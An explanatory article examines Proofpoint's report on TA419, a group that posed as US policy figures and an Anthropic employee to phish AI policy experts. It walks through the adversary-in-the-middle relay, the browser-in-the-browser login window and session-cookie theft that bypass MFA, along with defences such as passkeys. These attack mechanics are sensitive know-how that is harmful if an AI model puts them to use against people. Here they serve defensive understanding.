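# Proofpoint's report that suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders

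## What Proofpoint reported in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the email-security company Proofpoint reported that a group of hackers had posed as well-known people in US policy circles to steal the logins of AI policy experts. Proofpoint calls the group TA419 and considers it aligned with China. The hackers impersonated a former White House technology official, an economist and a senior employee of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and approached people at US think tanks, universities and law firms. Proofpoint believes they wanted to learn where American AI policy was heading.

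Proofpoint published its findings in *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), the first public report on TA419, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Proofpoint counted fewer than 10 targets at a handful of organisations, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Proofpoint did not name the targets, but Reuters identified one as Alex Engler, who used to work at the White House and now runs a University of Pennsylvania centre on media, technology and democracy. RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* reported that specialists had so far found no confirmation of a successful break-in.

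### What the hackers tried to take

TA419 uses credential phishing, which means tricking people into entering login details where an attacker can take them. A stolen password alone is now often useless because many organisations use multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof, such as a one-time code, besides the password. After a successful login, the site issues a session cookie, a small file that keeps the browser signed in. An attacker who copies a valid session cookie can often use the account without the password or the code.

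The group's fake Microsoft login page could capture all three, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026). A Microsoft work account usually holds a person's email, calendar and shared documents, so a single valid session could have exposed much of what a policy analyst writes and receives.

Some outlets report that the hackers used malware as well as stealing logins. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, wrote that later messages either carried files containing malware or tried to trick people into giving up their passwords, and RBC-Ukraine also mentions a malicious document. Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine describe the attack step by step and mention only links to the login page. The theft of logins is therefore much better documented than the use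 of malware.

### The dates

Proofpoint traces TA419's phishing back to at least April 2025. Since then, the group has targeted staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the US and Japan. Most of that activity had no particular connection to AI. Mark Kelly, the Proofpoint analyst who wrote up the findings, said the group usually focuses on defence, national security, energy, international relations and foreign policy. In ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*, he described the targeting of AI policy experts as an extension of those interests.

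The group's first known AI-themed approach came in February 2026, when it wrote to an AI policy analyst at a US think tank, posing as the Anthropic employee. On 8 July 2026 it began a series of campaigns in which the hackers first posed as Lynne Parker, who had served as principal deputy director of the White House's science and technology office. In later emails they used the name of Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. (Stan mistakenly gives Crebo-Rediker's first name as Caroline.) Proofpoint published its report about twelve weeks after the July emails started.

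### Who the "AI insiders" and "AI experts" were

Of the three people the hackers are known to have impersonated, only the Anthropic employee worked at an AI company. Parker became known in this field as a government official, and Crebo-Rediker is a former State Department economist. The phrase "US AI insiders" in Stan's headline can therefore mislead, because it suggests people inside the AI companies.

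The targets worked on AI policy and did not build models. Proofpoint told Reuters that they included experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee to target AI*, called them policy researchers, and ynet's *התחזו לעובדי אנת'רופיק* described them at more length as people who work on how the United States should oversee the technology. The Straits Times headline called them "AI experts", which could easily mean engineers or scientists.

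The distinction affects what the hackers could have stolen. A policy expert's mailbox is likely to contain draft papers, comments on proposed rules and correspondence with officials, but unlikely to contain the code of an AI system. In May 2024 Proofpoint reported that a hacking group had sent malware to fewer than 10 people connected with one leading US AI organisation. The experts in the title of Axios' account, *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024), were much closer to the technology.

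### Proofpoint as a source

Proofpoint sells software that protects organisations' email. Customers can route incoming mail through Proofpoint's gateway, a server that checks each message before it reaches the inbox. They can also have the software check messages in their mail service through an API, a channel through which programs exchange data. Either way, Proofpoint sees mail addressed to a great many organisations. The data a security company collects from the systems it protects, here mainly customers' email, is called telemetry.

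Telemetry lets analysts link emails that look ordinary on their own. TA419's opening emails contained no malicious link, so an automatic filter had little to detect. An analyst who finds one can search other customers' mail for the same sender, wording or web domain to find other emails from the same campaign.

Proofpoint can most easily detect attacks on its own customers. It might never have known if TA419 had also written to private addresses, or to think tanks that use another supplier. "Fewer than 10" is therefore best read as a count of the targets Proofpoint knows about, and RBC-Ukraine relays a warning that the full scale could be larger.

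Proofpoint's earlier work shows that its telemetry can lag behind events. *Phish and Chips*, its report on espionage against Taiwan's semiconductor industry, acknowledges that others had publicly reported Chinese hacking of chip companies, while Proofpoint itself had seen only sporadic cases until several campaigns appeared in its data in March 2025. The report also notes that many established China-aligned groups had shifted towards breaking in through edge devices, the routers and firewalls at the border of a network, which doesn't require email.

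Proofpoint also has a commercial interest in reports like this one. It sells email filtering, services that detect account takeovers and lookalike domains, and security training for staff, and its target customers include federal agencies and universities. It also offers a tool for supervising employees' use of Claude. An account of spies posing as a White House official and an Anthropic employee is good advertising for all of these products. The company therefore has a reason to publish, to choose cases with famous names and to stress the danger. It has much less reason to invent emails, because the supposed recipients could contradict it. The report's main technical advice is to adopt passkeys (a login method that works only on the web address where the user registered it), which does not depend on buying Proofpoint's filters.

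Part of Proofpoint's account has outside support. Engler told Reuters that he had received an email that appeared to come from Parker, and Parker said she knew of two people who had received suspicious messages in her name in early July. Their statements establish that someone impersonated her, but not who did it.

In a separate case, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, investigated hackers who sought access to email accounts and found infrastructure and activity that Proofpoint had also documented. Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* (2026) supports Proofpoint's general competence at tracing Chinese phishing operations, but it does not test the company's findings on TA419.

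### How Proofpoint labels groups

Security companies seldom know the names of the people behind an attack, so they give each threat actor (a person or group that carries out cyberattacks) their own label. Analysts start by grouping incidents that share features such as malware, servers, wording or targets into a cluster. Proofpoint gives a new cluster a provisional name beginning with UNK_, then assigns a number beginning with TA once it has watched the activity for long enough.

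Deciding what belongs in a cluster takes judgement. In 2025 Proofpoint found a group, UNK_FistBump, and decided to keep it separate from an established group, TA415, for the time being. The two had much in common. Both used Voldemort, a custom program for secret remote access that Proofpoint had previously seen only TA415 use, and both had sent phishing emails from hijacked accounts at Taiwanese universities. But UNK_FistBump installed some of its malware in a different way and ran it from a server at a fixed address, while TA415 usually hid its servers behind the internet company Cloudflare. Chinese espionage groups also tend to share tools.

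The company revises such decisions. Proofpoint's *10 Things I Hate About Attribution* describes a set of campaigns that analysts first assigned to an existing group, TA829, and then moved to a new cluster, UNK_GreenSec, after examining the malware more closely. The analysts left four explanations open, including that the two groups bought services from the same supplier and that they were a single group.

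The number in "TA419" means that Proofpoint regards the 2025 and 2026 emails as the work of one group with a track record. It does not indicate whether a government is involved, because Proofpoint also numbers criminal groups in the same series. For example, *Chinese-Speaking Actor TA4922 Widens Its Global Reach* (Mascellino, 2026) describes TA4922 as a cybercrime group.

Other companies have their own systems for classifying and naming hacking groups. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses three levels (activity clusters, temporary threat groups and named threat actors), while Proofpoint uses two. Google has switched to two-word names, saying that defenders learn too little from sequential numbers. The same group can therefore have several names. TA415, for example, is also called APT41 and Brass Typhoon. If another company already tracks the hackers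 behind TA419, it may well use a different name for them.

### What "China-aligned" means

Proofpoint uses "China-aligned" for a group whose activity appears to serve the interests of the Chinese state. The term does not specify which body, if any, directs the group. The group could be an intelligence service, a private contractor or a team that collects material hoping to sell it. "State-sponsored" is a stronger claim because it means that a government pays for, orders or otherwise supports the work.

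TA829, the group in the UNK_GreenSec case, is mainly criminal, but after the invasion of Ukraine it also began to spy there. Proofpoint describes that espionage as aligned with Russian state interests but says it is unclear whether the Russian government gives the group any guidance or tasks. By contrast, SecurityWeek reports that TA415 operates as a private government contractor in the Chinese city of Chengdu, under the company name Chengdu 404 Network Technology. The press accounts of TA419 don't identify a company, ministry or person behind the group.

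Proofpoint does not always distinguish between the two terms, however. *Phish and Chips* describes three groups as "Chinese state-sponsored" in its opening summary and as "China-aligned" in the pages that follow. The milder term therefore does not imply that Proofpoint doubts the state's involvement, only that the company is not asserting it by using that term.

Much of the press went further than Proofpoint's label. The Straits Times and ITPro wrote of "Chinese hackers", which assigns a nationality to people whom nobody has publicly identified. Help Net Security had "Chinese spies" in its headline, and RBC-Ukraine said that the Chinese government supports the group. DiMolfetta's "China-linked" and Stan's "suspected" are closer to Proofpoint's wording. "Chinese-speaking", which Axios used for the hackers of 2024 and Mascellino for TA4922, is weaker than any of these, because people in Taiwan,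 Singapore and many other places also speak Chinese. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment on TA419, and Beijing has long denied that it carries out cyberespionage.

### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the case, and they answer different questions:

- The emails and the statements of Engler and Parker can establish whom the hackers approached and under what pretext.
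- The workings of the fake login page reveal what it was able to steal, though not whether it stole anything.
- The group's web domains, servers, tools and choice of targets bear on who sent the emails, and they are what Proofpoint relies on when it points to China.
- Earlier espionage cases and the policy disputes of 2026 help with the question of motive, where the evidence is mostly circumstantial.
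- Trials and field data on phishing, nearly all of them from other settings, indicate which defences would probably have worked against an attack of this type.

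## The emails, and what their recipients said

In all three impersonations, the hackers used a real person's name and proposed professional work. They tried to steal the recipient's login only later in the exchange.

### The Anthropic employee

Help Net Security reported that the February email to a think-tank analyst had the subject line "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". This referred to a debate over the US military's use of Anthropic's models.

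The sender's employer was probably the main attraction for an analyst who follows that debate. Outsiders who write about military AI mostly work from public statements, so someone inside the company would be a useful contact. The request was also ordinary, since companies do ask policy researchers for comments, and giving an opinion on a public dispute doesn't seem to reveal anything sensitive.

The outlets name neither the employee nor the analyst, and they disagree about the employee's rank. Help Net Security and ITPro describe a senior employee, El Cronista's *La política de IA de EEUU, en la mira* describes a senior executive, and RBC-Ukraine describes a top manager. "Senior employee" is probably Proofpoint's wording, since the English-language outlets use it and the higher titles appear only in translation.

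El Cronista reports that this approach, too, led to a page for stealing logins. According to RBC-Ukraine, the hackers tried this during a correspondence, which suggests that in February, as in July, they waited before sending the link.

### Lynne Parker

From 8 July the group sent emails posing as Lynne Parker, who used to work in the White House office that advises the president on science and technology. RBC-Ukraine notes that she was a senior White House technology official under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden, so her name could appeal to experts close to either party. Many people who work on federal AI policy would know of her, and some would have met her.

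Her status as a former official may also have helped the hackers, because someone who has left government could plausibly write from a private account. A serving official would normally use a government address, so a recipient might notice a different one. The outlets don't give the addresses the hackers used, so it is unclear how closely these resembled a real one.

The emails invited experts to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee", which the hackers had made up. Its name resembles those of many real bodies. Finding nothing about the committee online would have been only weak evidence that it was fake, because a committee still recruiting members may not have a website yet.

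RBC-Ukraine says these emails went to American lawyers. That is too narrow, because Alex Engler, who received one, works at a university.

### Heidi Crebo-Rediker

The group then posed as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, a former State Department economist. The emails in her name probably asked recipients to contribute to a report for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations on AI export controls and supply chains. Export controls, which are government limits on what companies may sell abroad, affect both trade and diplomacy, so a request about them was believable coming from her.

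The Senate committee, unlike the advisory committee, exists. Think-tank staff and academics often advise congressional committees, and many count it as a success when a committee uses their work, so an expert would have had good reason to answer quickly. The outlets don't say whether the committee was preparing such a report, but a recipient could have asked its staff.

Most outlets list the two names and two stories the hackers used in July without saying which name went with which story. RBC-Ukraine connects Parker with the advisory committee, and Engler's recollection of the email he received fits that. That would pair Crebo-Rediker with the Senate report, though the hackers could have used either story under either name.

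The press may have left out other impersonations. Proofpoint's summary refers to "prominent economists", but the outlets name only one. The plural could be loose wording.

### Why the first email held no link

The hackers sent a link, supposedly to more information, only if the recipient replied. The link was a shortened URL, which forwards the browser to another address, so the recipient couldn't see the real destination before clicking. It led to a fake page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service.

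An email filter typically checks attachments for malware, where links lead and the sender's record. With a plain-text invitation, it can judge only the sender and the wording. Proofpoint says in *Fraud Trends* that its software can judge wording well, and that it blocks "pure social engineering" (deception that needs no malicious link or file) at a rate equivalent to its rate for malware and credential phishing.

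That is a vendor's description of its own product, and it concerns a different kind of email. In the frauds Proofpoint classifies there, such as false invoices, redirected salaries, gift-card requests and extortion, the sender wants money. TA419 began by asking for an expert's time. Policy researchers receive many genuine requests of that kind, so a filter strict enough to stop the false ones would probably stop real ones too.

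The second email contained a link that a filter could examine, but by then the recipient had joined the conversation, and some filters are more lenient with known correspondents. Holding back the link also kept it out of most mailboxes. A security analyst who found one of the opening emails could not follow it to the phishing site, so the site was more likely to stay off the lists of dangerous addresses that filters use.

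ynet reports that the hackers sent the link only once the target had begun to trust the sender. Staff training commonly warns people about links in unexpected emails, but a person who has agreed to join a committee expects documents. *TA419 Impersonates US Officials Using Frameless BitB for AI Espionage*, an article by the Ohio IT company Capstone Technologies Group, singles out the delay in sending the link as what separates the campaign from routine phishing.

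The hackers in Proofpoint's 2024 case were more direct. According to Axios, they used a free email account to pose as a user having trouble with an AI tool, and attached a file that supposedly explained the problem but contained malware. A filter could inspect the file on arrival, and the recipient had to decide right away whether to open it.

TA419's approach takes more work because somebody has to read each reply and answer it in character. It also gives the recipient time to make enquiries before receiving anything to click.

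### What Engler and Parker said

Engler told Reuters on 30 September, the day before Proofpoint's findings became public, that the email in Parker's name had invited him "to join a new AI policy project". In the Reuters story in The Straits Times, he said it "felt slightly, nebulously off". He asked others in the field about it and realised he was dealing with an impostor.

Engler had a vague impression that something was wrong, but did not point to a misspelt name, a strange address or any other particular mistake. ynet's retelling adds that the message had no obvious warning signs. A vague impression is hard to teach, but his next step, checking with people he knew, is easier to copy. Proofpoint later gave likely targets similar advice, telling them to verify unexpected approaches through another channel.

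Reuters does not say whether Engler answered the email before he checked. If he didn't, he would not have received the link, and his account would cover only the first stage of the attack. He also told Reuters that he could not speculate about why anyone would want to hack him.

Parker knew of two recipients, one of whom was Engler. She dated the messages to early July, which matches Proofpoint's starting date. She didn't explain how she had learned of them, but most likely recipients, or colleagues they had consulted, contacted her. A well-known name makes an invitation more attractive, but also easier to check in a field where many people know each other.

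She also offered an informed opinion on the allegation of Chinese involvement, saying it made sense to her given the competition between the two countries over AI, "if that indeed was what the objective was".

The other two impersonations lack this kind of support. Reuters, Help Net Security, ITPro and Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026) include no statement from Crebo-Rediker, Anthropic or any recipient other than Engler. Help Net Security reproduces an image of the email about the AI supply chain report, but the image came from Proofpoint. Proofpoint is the only public source for the February email and those in Crebo-Rediker's name. There is no particular reason to doubt its account of them, since its account of the Parker emails matches what two outsiders remember.

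### How many people the group approached

Reuters gives Proofpoint's figure of fewer than 10 people while discussing the recent emails to AI experts, and ynet applies it to the latest wave of attacks. The figure therefore covers the July campaigns, but it cannot cover everything TA419 has done since April 2025. It is unclear whether it also includes the analyst approached in February. If it does, Proofpoint knows of at most eight people who received the July emails.

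The limits of Proofpoint's telemetry and the delayed link both make an undercount more likely. A filter that recognises a malicious file can alert analysts, who can then search for more copies, but it won't flag an invitation to join a committee. A recipient who deletes the invitation as dull will probably never report it.

Checking whether Engler and the second person Parker knew about are on Proofpoint's list of targets could help test the figure, but nobody has published that comparison. Reuters found Engler without Proofpoint's help and described him as one of the targets the company had identified, though Proofpoint has declined to name them. If both people are on the list, the company probably saw a good share of the campaign. If either is missing, it overlooked at least one recipient in a very small group.

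There is also a practical reason to think the campaign really was small. The hackers had to answer each reply convincingly, and their targets belonged to overlapping professional circles. If a hundred targets had received the same invitation from Parker, several would probably have mentioned it to one another or to her within days. The hackers could keep up the pretence for longer by writing to a few people at a time.

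The campaign matters even though it had few targets, because one expert's mailbox holds messages from many other people, who may never learn that someone has copied what they wrote.

### Whether anyone lost an account

The hackers are not publicly known to have breached any account in these campaigns. ynet is more cautious than RBC-Ukraine, saying there is no evidence that everyone targeted was fooled or that all the accounts were breached. Read literally, this means some attempts could have succeeded, although ynet doesn't report any that did.

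Infosecurity Magazine's statement that TA419 "walks away with the session cookies" describes what the fake login page does when a victim uses it, though it can be read as a report of an actual theft. Help Net Security uses the conditional, saying that the cookies would give the attackers access.

Proofpoint's description of the second email suggests that the hackers got at least one reply. They sent the link only to people who replied, so Proofpoint could most easily have learned about it from one of those recipients. But an analyst could have replied in a recipient's place, and a recipient who replied may not have clicked the link or entered a password.

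Several parties could know more than they have said. Microsoft and the targets' employers have login records, which might show a session from an unfamiliar place. Proofpoint can see the emails and may see a click, but it might not see what then happened inside a Microsoft account. Victims might not have noticed anything, because the fake page passed their details to Microsoft and the login appeared to succeed. An employer that discovered a break-in might keep quiet. The lack of a confirmed victim is therefore only weak evidence that the campaign failed.

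### Malware or a fake login page

Like Stan and RBC-Ukraine, The News International mentions malware. Its *Chinese hackers impersonate US official to gather intelligence on AI policy* (2026) says the impersonations served to "distribute malware and attempt credential theft".

These three reports are probably not independent. The News International credits CNN for its sentence. Stan drew on both CNN and Reuters. The Reuters story says only that the emails steered people towards websites that steal passwords, so the detail about infected files in Stan's article probably came from CNN too. RBC-Ukraine cites Proofpoint's analysts but doesn't quote them on this point.

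The outlets that most closely follow Proofpoint's report describe a link to a fake login page. Help Net Security quotes Mark Kelly of Proofpoint as writing that the link "ultimately led to a fake OneDrive AitM credential phishing page". (An AitM, or adversary-in-the-middle, page relays the victim's login to the real site.) ITPro, Infosecurity Magazine and El Cronista describe the same sequence and mention no infected attachment. In its own summary, Proofpoint calls the July activity "credential phishing campaigns". *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also describes an attempt to steal access to cloud accounts.

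The fake login page is almost certainly the correct version for the emails to AI experts, because Kelly's own words deserve more weight than another reporter's paraphrase. The fake OneDrive page displayed a folder of documents, and clicking on one opened the fake login window. A reporter working quickly could easily have mistaken a document that leads to a stolen password for one that contains malware.

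Reuters reported that Proofpoint attributed the emails to the group partly because of the "types of malware" it used, but that phrase remains unexplained. It could refer to malware from other TA419 campaigns, or Reuters may have used "malware" loosely for the phishing software. According to The News International, Kelly told CNN that his reasons included "technical artifacts", which fits the second reading because that broader term can include the code of a phishing page.

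The two versions require different responses from recipients. Malware runs on the victim's computer, which may need cleaning or replacing. A stolen session gives access to the online account, so the employer has to end every open session and change the password.

### Whether AI wrote the emails

None of the outlets reports that the hackers used AI to write the emails, or quotes Proofpoint as suggesting it. The title of the company's report, *Hallucinating Credibility*, plays on the term for an AI model's false statements because the emails were about AI, and isn't evidence of how the hackers wrote them.

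The emails alone probably wouldn't show whether the hackers used a chatbot to write them. Either a chatbot or a competent writer can produce a polite invitation in good English, and Engler's feeling that something was off is consistent with both. Better evidence would be an instruction to a chatbot left in the text, or drafts that an AI company found in its records. No such evidence has appeared in the coverage.

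AI could have helped the hackers with their English, background reading on export controls, or quick replies in the style of a particular person. But there were fewer than 10 known targets, so one person with good English and some knowledge of Washington could have written every message by hand.

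## How the fake login page took over an account

The attempt to steal a login began with a shortened link, which TA419 sent to recipients who answered its invitations. By analysing the phishing kit, the software behind the fake page, Proofpoint could explain how the theft would have worked, from the click to the stolen session.

TA419's fake login page passed each of the victim's entries to Microsoft in real time and passed Microsoft's responses back. Most phishing sites are little more than static copies of a login page, according to Krebs on Security's *‘Starkiller’ Phishing Service Proxies Real Login Pages, MFA* (2026). A static copy records what the victim types but doesn't log anyone in.

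Suppose an analyst at a think tank has agreed to join the fake committee. She logs in to her Microsoft work account with a password and a one-time code from an app on her phone.

### From the link to the folder of documents

The analyst clicks the link, and her browser goes through several redirects to a site the hackers control. She sees what looks like OneDrive loading. Help Net Security reports that behind the loading screen, the site runs Turnstile, a Cloudflare service that tells people from automated programs. Microsoft has no sign of the attack yet, and the hackers know only that somebody with an ordinary browser has followed the link.

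The bot check was probably meant to block email filters, which often open links automatically. A filter that failed the check would get no further than the loading screen and might classify the link as harmless.

Criminals use similar methods, some of them more elaborate, so a chain of redirects and checks is not a sign of a state's involvement. Elastic's *Detecting Tycoon 2FA AiTM attacks across Entra ID and Google Workspace* describes a kit that diverts visitors to a harmless decoy if their network address belongs to a hosting company on its list, since security scanners often use such companies' servers. The kit also shows a blank page to anyone on a Linux desktop, probably because its makers assume Linux users are more likely to be security researchers. Microsoft (2026) described a large campaign of phishing emails about codes of conduct that also led victims through several steps before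 the theft.

Once the analyst's browser passes the bot check, it moves to a different domain, which hosts the phishing page. The page shows her a OneDrive folder with a list of documents. Using two domains probably helped the hackers, because a filter that read the email would find only the shortened link, which leads first to the site with the bot check.

When the target clicks a document or the sign-in prompt, a login window opens. This is unlikely to surprise her, since OneDrive often asks people to sign in before opening a shared file. She hasn't typed anything yet, so she can still close the page without losing her account.

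### Why checking the address bar fails

The login window is part of the hackers' web page, made to look like a separate Chrome window with Microsoft's address at the top. The page draws the frame, the buttons and the address bar, so the hackers can put any text in that bar.

Security researchers call this a browser-in-the-browser window. A researcher known as mr.d0x first documented the technique in March 2022, according to The Hacker News (2025), and it later appeared in Sneaky 2FA, a kit that criminals rent to steal Microsoft logins. The technique works partly because many genuine websites open a small separate window when users sign in with a Microsoft or Google account.

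Staff training often tells people to check the address bar before they enter a password. The analyst may do this and still be deceived, because her screen now shows two address bars. The real one, at the top of her browser, shows the hackers' domain. The fake one shows the correct address, and she is likely to read it because it is right above the password box. TechNadu's *Sneaky2FA Phishing Kit Adopts Browser-in-the-Browser Tactics to Steal Credentials* says the criminal kit's false bar likewise deceives users who rely on checking the address.

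A better way to test such a window is to try dragging it outside the main browser, as ThaiCERT's *Sneaky2FA Attack Toolkit Upgrades Browser-in-the-Browser Techniques to Steal Microsoft 365 Accounts* advises. A fake window is drawn inside the page and cannot leave it. Users can also check the taskbar, where a real window may have its own icon, but both tests help only people who are already suspicious.

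Users can also spot the fake browser window by its appearance. The Sneaky 2FA window changes its appearance to match Windows or macOS. Descriptions of TA419's page mention only a Chrome window, which might look odd to someone who uses Firefox or Safari.

TA419 drew its window with Frameless BitB, an open-source tool. "BitB" stands for browser-in-the-browser. Capstone Technologies Group explains that older versions of the trick loaded the login form through an iframe, an element that displays one web page inside another. Microsoft and other login providers instruct browsers not to display their login pages inside other sites' frames. Frameless BitB avoids this restriction by building the window directly into the page instead of using an iframe.

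### What happens to the password and the code

The analyst now logs in. The table follows her entries one at a time. The hackers' server stands between her browser and Microsoft throughout.

| The analyst's step | What she sees next | What Microsoft sees | What the hackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| She enters her email address | A request for her password | Someone starting to log in to her account from the hackers' server | The name of the account, which they probably knew already |
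| She enters her password | A request for the code from her phone | The correct password | A password they can try again later |
| She enters the one-time code | What looks like a normal login | The correct code, in time | A code that they cannot use for another login |
| The login finishes | Nothing that clearly reveals the theft | A successful login, for which it issues a session cookie | The session cookie, and with it the open account |

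The password request may look convincing because it can come from Microsoft. Elastic notes that Tycoon 2FA often fetches the logo and colours of the victim's employer from the real login service. A relay can do this easily, but someone making a static copy would have to prepare each employer's version in advance.

The code in this example is genuine. The analyst's own app produced it, and Microsoft was right to accept it. A correct code confirms that someone with access to her phone is taking part in the login at that moment, but not that the code came straight from her browser. Researchers at the security company Abnormal AI, quoted by Krebs on Security, say that MFA can be neutralised by relaying "despite functioning exactly as designed".

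A code sent by text message would fail in the same way. A request to approve the login in an app would also fail, because the analyst believes the login is her own and would approve it.

MFA still protects the analyst against someone who has only her password. The relay bypasses it because she enters the code herself, for a login that already runs through the hackers' server.

The session cookie is more useful to the hackers than either of the things the analyst typed, because it lets them skip both login steps. Microsoft sends it back over the connection that carried the login, so it reaches the hackers' server before it could reach her browser. They can then load it into their own browser and continue her session.

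Changing the password may not be enough to end that session. The Hacker News reports that the French security company Lexfo uncovered three phishing operations, one of which had set its stolen Microsoft cookies to last a year. Lexfo found that such a login could survive a password reset and stay usable for months, unless the employer had a system that rechecks sessions after they begin.

### Whether the relay would pass every check

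Many employers add rules, which Microsoft calls conditional access, that check circumstances such as where a login comes from or which device the person is using. Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine both write that these checks would succeed, as would the password and code checks. El Cronista more cautiously writes that the checks can work properly for the victim while the attacker captures the cookies.

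A login through the fake page would satisfy a rule that only requires MFA, because the analyst completes MFA. It should fail a rule that admits only logins from the employer's own network, because Microsoft sees the address of the hackers' server instead of hers. The Hacker News recommends such location rules, together with continuous rechecking, so that Microsoft reconsiders a stolen session when it is used from outside the permitted range. But think-tank staff and academics travel and work from home, so their employers may be reluctant to restrict logins to a few places.

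The relay can also leave traces. In a separate case involving a group it calls Storm-2755, Microsoft found that its sign-in records showed an interruption (code 50199) after a victim entered a password on a fake page. Elastic found a different pattern with Tycoon 2FA. The same account was active within minutes from both a rented cloud server, which ran the relay, and what looked like a home internet connection, which the criminals used to explore the account. These patterns may not apply to TA419, but an employer looking for a break-in could start by checking for them.

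### What TA419 added to the tool

TA419 added its own script to Frameless BitB. Help Net Security reports that the script shows the hackers how far the victim has got with the login, gives them a live view of the session, and automates two steps.

Live tracking suits a campaign with so few targets. The hackers had already spent time writing to the analyst, and one of them could watch her try to log in. If she stopped after entering her password, they would see this and could send a friendly message asking whether she was having trouble with the documents. Nobody has reported that they did this, but it is a plausible reason to want the feature.

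The script also accepts Microsoft's "Keep me signed in" prompt on the victim's behalf. The prompt lets people stay logged in after they close the browser. According to Infosecurity Magazine, accepting it makes the stolen session last longer. Given the choice, the analyst might have refused, particularly on a shared computer.

The remaining addition concerns one-time codes, which the script submits "as soon as they validate", according to Help Net Security, or "the moment they are accepted", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Taken literally, both descriptions are puzzling, because Microsoft can't accept a code before it receives one. They most likely mean that the script checks whether the analyst has typed something in the right form, such as six digits, and then sends it without waiting for her to press a button. This would save a few seconds, which matters because many codes expire quickly,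 and would remove a last chance for her to hesitate.

None of this required unusual skill, since the features were already common in cybercrime. The criminal service Starkiller lets its customers watch a victim's screen live and automatically alerts them to each new login, according to Krebs on Security. SC Media's *BigBear 2.0 phishing campaign compromises MFA-protected Microsoft accounts* describes another criminal service that ticks "Keep me signed in" automatically. TA419's script does show that the group could adapt an existing tool to its needs.

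### The part that Evilginx played

Frameless BitB mainly draws the fake window, though some accounts describe it as the whole kit. Another program, probably Evilginx, has to carry the traffic between the victim and Microsoft.

Evilginx is an open-source relay that passes a login to the genuine site and copies the session cookie the site returns, as in the analyst's example. According to BGR's *Two-Factor Authentication Is No Longer As Safe Thanks To This Cybersecurity Trick*, security teams use it in phishing simulations to find weaknesses in an organisation's MFA, and hackers have adapted it for real attacks.

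Two pieces of evidence connect Evilginx with TA419. First, Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and threat actors run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists Proofpoint's October report among the articles related to *TA406 Pivots to the Front* by Lesnewich, Kelly and Naumaan (2025), and labels the October report "Evilginx" and "TA419" without explaining either label. Second, the published Frameless BitB code was built for use with Evilginx and a Microsoft login page, according to the developer's description reproduced in Kali Linux Tutorials' *Frameless BITB*.

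Together these make Evilginx the most likely relay, but they don't prove it was used. Someone who customised Frameless BitB could have connected it to a different relay, and a catalogue might label a report with a tool that the report mentions only in passing. Help Net Security, ITPro and Infosecurity Magazine name only Frameless BitB.

The uncertainty matters little to a potential victim, since any relay of this type would steal the session in the same way. Resolving it would also do little to identify the hackers, because all three operations that Lexfo uncovered used modified copies of Evilginx, and none of the people running them had written the original.

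### The same login with a passkey

Now suppose the analyst's employer has replaced passwords and codes with passkeys. When she registered hers, her device created two matching keys. Microsoft holds the public key, and her device or its password manager keeps the private one secret. To log her in, Microsoft sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and Microsoft checks the signature with the public key. She only has to unlock the device, for example with a fingerprint, so she has no password or code to type into a fake login page.

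The passkey is also tied to Microsoft's web address. ITPro reports that Proofpoint advised using "origin-bound" authentication, where the origin is the address of the page that asks for the login. The browser takes this address from its actual connection to the website, so a false address bar drawn on the page doesn't affect it.

As before, the analyst follows the link, passes the bot check, opens the folder and clicks a document. The fake login window appears, she enters her email address, and the hackers' server passes it to Microsoft. Microsoft responds with a challenge, which the server passes back to her browser.

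The attack stops here because the passkey is tied to Microsoft's address and the page asking for it is on the hackers' domain. The browser refuses the request, and the analyst sees an error or finds that no passkey is available. Microsoft sees an unfinished login. The hackers don't get a session cookie and have only her email address, which they already had.

The attackers couldn't solve this by changing the challenge to name their own domain, because the analyst's device has no passkey for that domain. Even if she created one, Microsoft would not recognise its signature.

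With this protection, the login would fail even if the analyst believed the invitation and checked the wrong address bar. This only works if the employer has disabled weaker login methods. The BigBear service blocks passkeys on its fake page so that victims fall back on a password and another form of MFA that it can relay. Nobody has reported that TA419's kit does this, but an analyst whose passkey failed might choose the password herself if Microsoft still offered it.

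Another attack uses Microsoft's real login page instead of a fake one. Microsoft lets people log in on devices without a proper keyboard, such as meeting-room screens, by typing a short code into a Microsoft page on another device. One of the operators whom Lexfo investigated sent victims such a code and asked them to enter it on that page. When the victims entered the code and logged in, they approved the attacker's session. A passkey works normally there, because the address really is Microsoft's. Lexfo counted 218 captured accounts from this campaign between June 2025 and July 2026. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft advises organisations to block this type of login wherever they can.

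A passkey also does not recover a session that someone has already stolen. The website checks the passkey at login, and an ordinary session cookie works afterwards without it. BGR is therefore wrong to suggest that a website would recognise an intruder with a stolen session and shut them out because the passkey belongs to the victim's device. BGR's advice to sign out of every session is sound, since that can make a stolen cookie useless.

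Hackers have also used the move to passkeys as a pretext to get into Microsoft accounts, as *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes. An employer that introduces passkeys therefore needs to tell staff how a genuine request to register one will arrive.

### What a stolen session would open

El Cronista reports that TA419's page targeted Microsoft 365 and Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organisations. Besides the analyst's own email and files, her session would probably have given the hackers access to the shared documents she could open in SharePoint. At a think tank, these might include colleagues' unpublished drafts.

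Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that intruders in the campaign they investigated reached email, OneDrive and SharePoint, and registered their own MFA method on compromised accounts. That would let them back in after the stolen session ended, especially if they also had the password. An employer cleaning up after such an attack has to close sessions and check for unfamiliar MFA methods.

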